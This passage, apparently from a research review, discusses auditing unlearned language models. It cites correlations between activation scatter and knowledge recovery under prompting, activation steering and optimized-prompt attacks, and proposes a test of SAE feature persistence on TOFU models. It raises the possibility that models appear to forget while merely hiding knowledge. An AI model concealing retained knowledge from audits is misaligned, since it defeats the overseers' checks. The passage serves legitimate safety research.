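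An audit score that agrees with relearning may not agree with other ways of recovering knowledge. Peleg and colleagues measured how much a model's activations scatter when it reads different questions about the same subject, after subtracting its activations for versions of the questions without the subject's name. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scatter tended to recover less knowledge from examples in the prompt (correlation −0.51), but more when an attacker steered the activations (+0.48) or optimized a string of text to add to the prompt (+0.45). The three correlations use different measures of scatter, so the type of attack may not be the only reason the sign changes.

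### An equivalent test for SAE features

To validate feature persistence in the same way, researchers would need to do the following:

1. Assemble many unlearned models from several methods, all starting from one original model, with a retain-only model for comparison. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35 at the usual significance level, they would need about 62 models. For a correlation of 0.18 they would need about 240.
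2. Find or train a dictionary that represents the forgotten knowledge. For TOFU this probably means training an SAE on text about the invented authors.
3. Select the features and check their labels before reading any unlearned model, using authors who play no part in the final test.
4. Calculate normalized persistence for each model, together with the reconstruction error and the same score for random features of similar activity.
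5. Fine-tune every model, including the retain-only one, on some forgotten authors, and measure recovery on the others.
6. Test whether persistence predicts recovery within each method, and whether it adds anything to answer probabilities, J-Access or the UDS. A dictionary is hard to justify if a cheaper score predicts just as well.
7. Train some models to silence the selected features, then check whether they recover less knowledge or simply hide it better.

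No published study appears to have checked SAE audit scores against both reference models and relearning. Yamashita and colleagues measured SAE features after ordinary unlearning, but used invented names in place of a retain-only model. Seo and Kim studied knowledge from pretraining, which wasn't feasible to rerun, and their main experiments don't include relearning. Kaleem used a model that was never taught the information and a relearning test, but no SAE. Dolgova and colleagues came closest. They compared features with those of retrained models and then tested relearning, but only in image classifiers and without SAEs.

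Much of the material for a first attempt already exists. The 398 TOFU models are public, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a model with one billion parameters is large enough for a useful experiment. The main thing missing is a dictionary with features for the forgotten authors.
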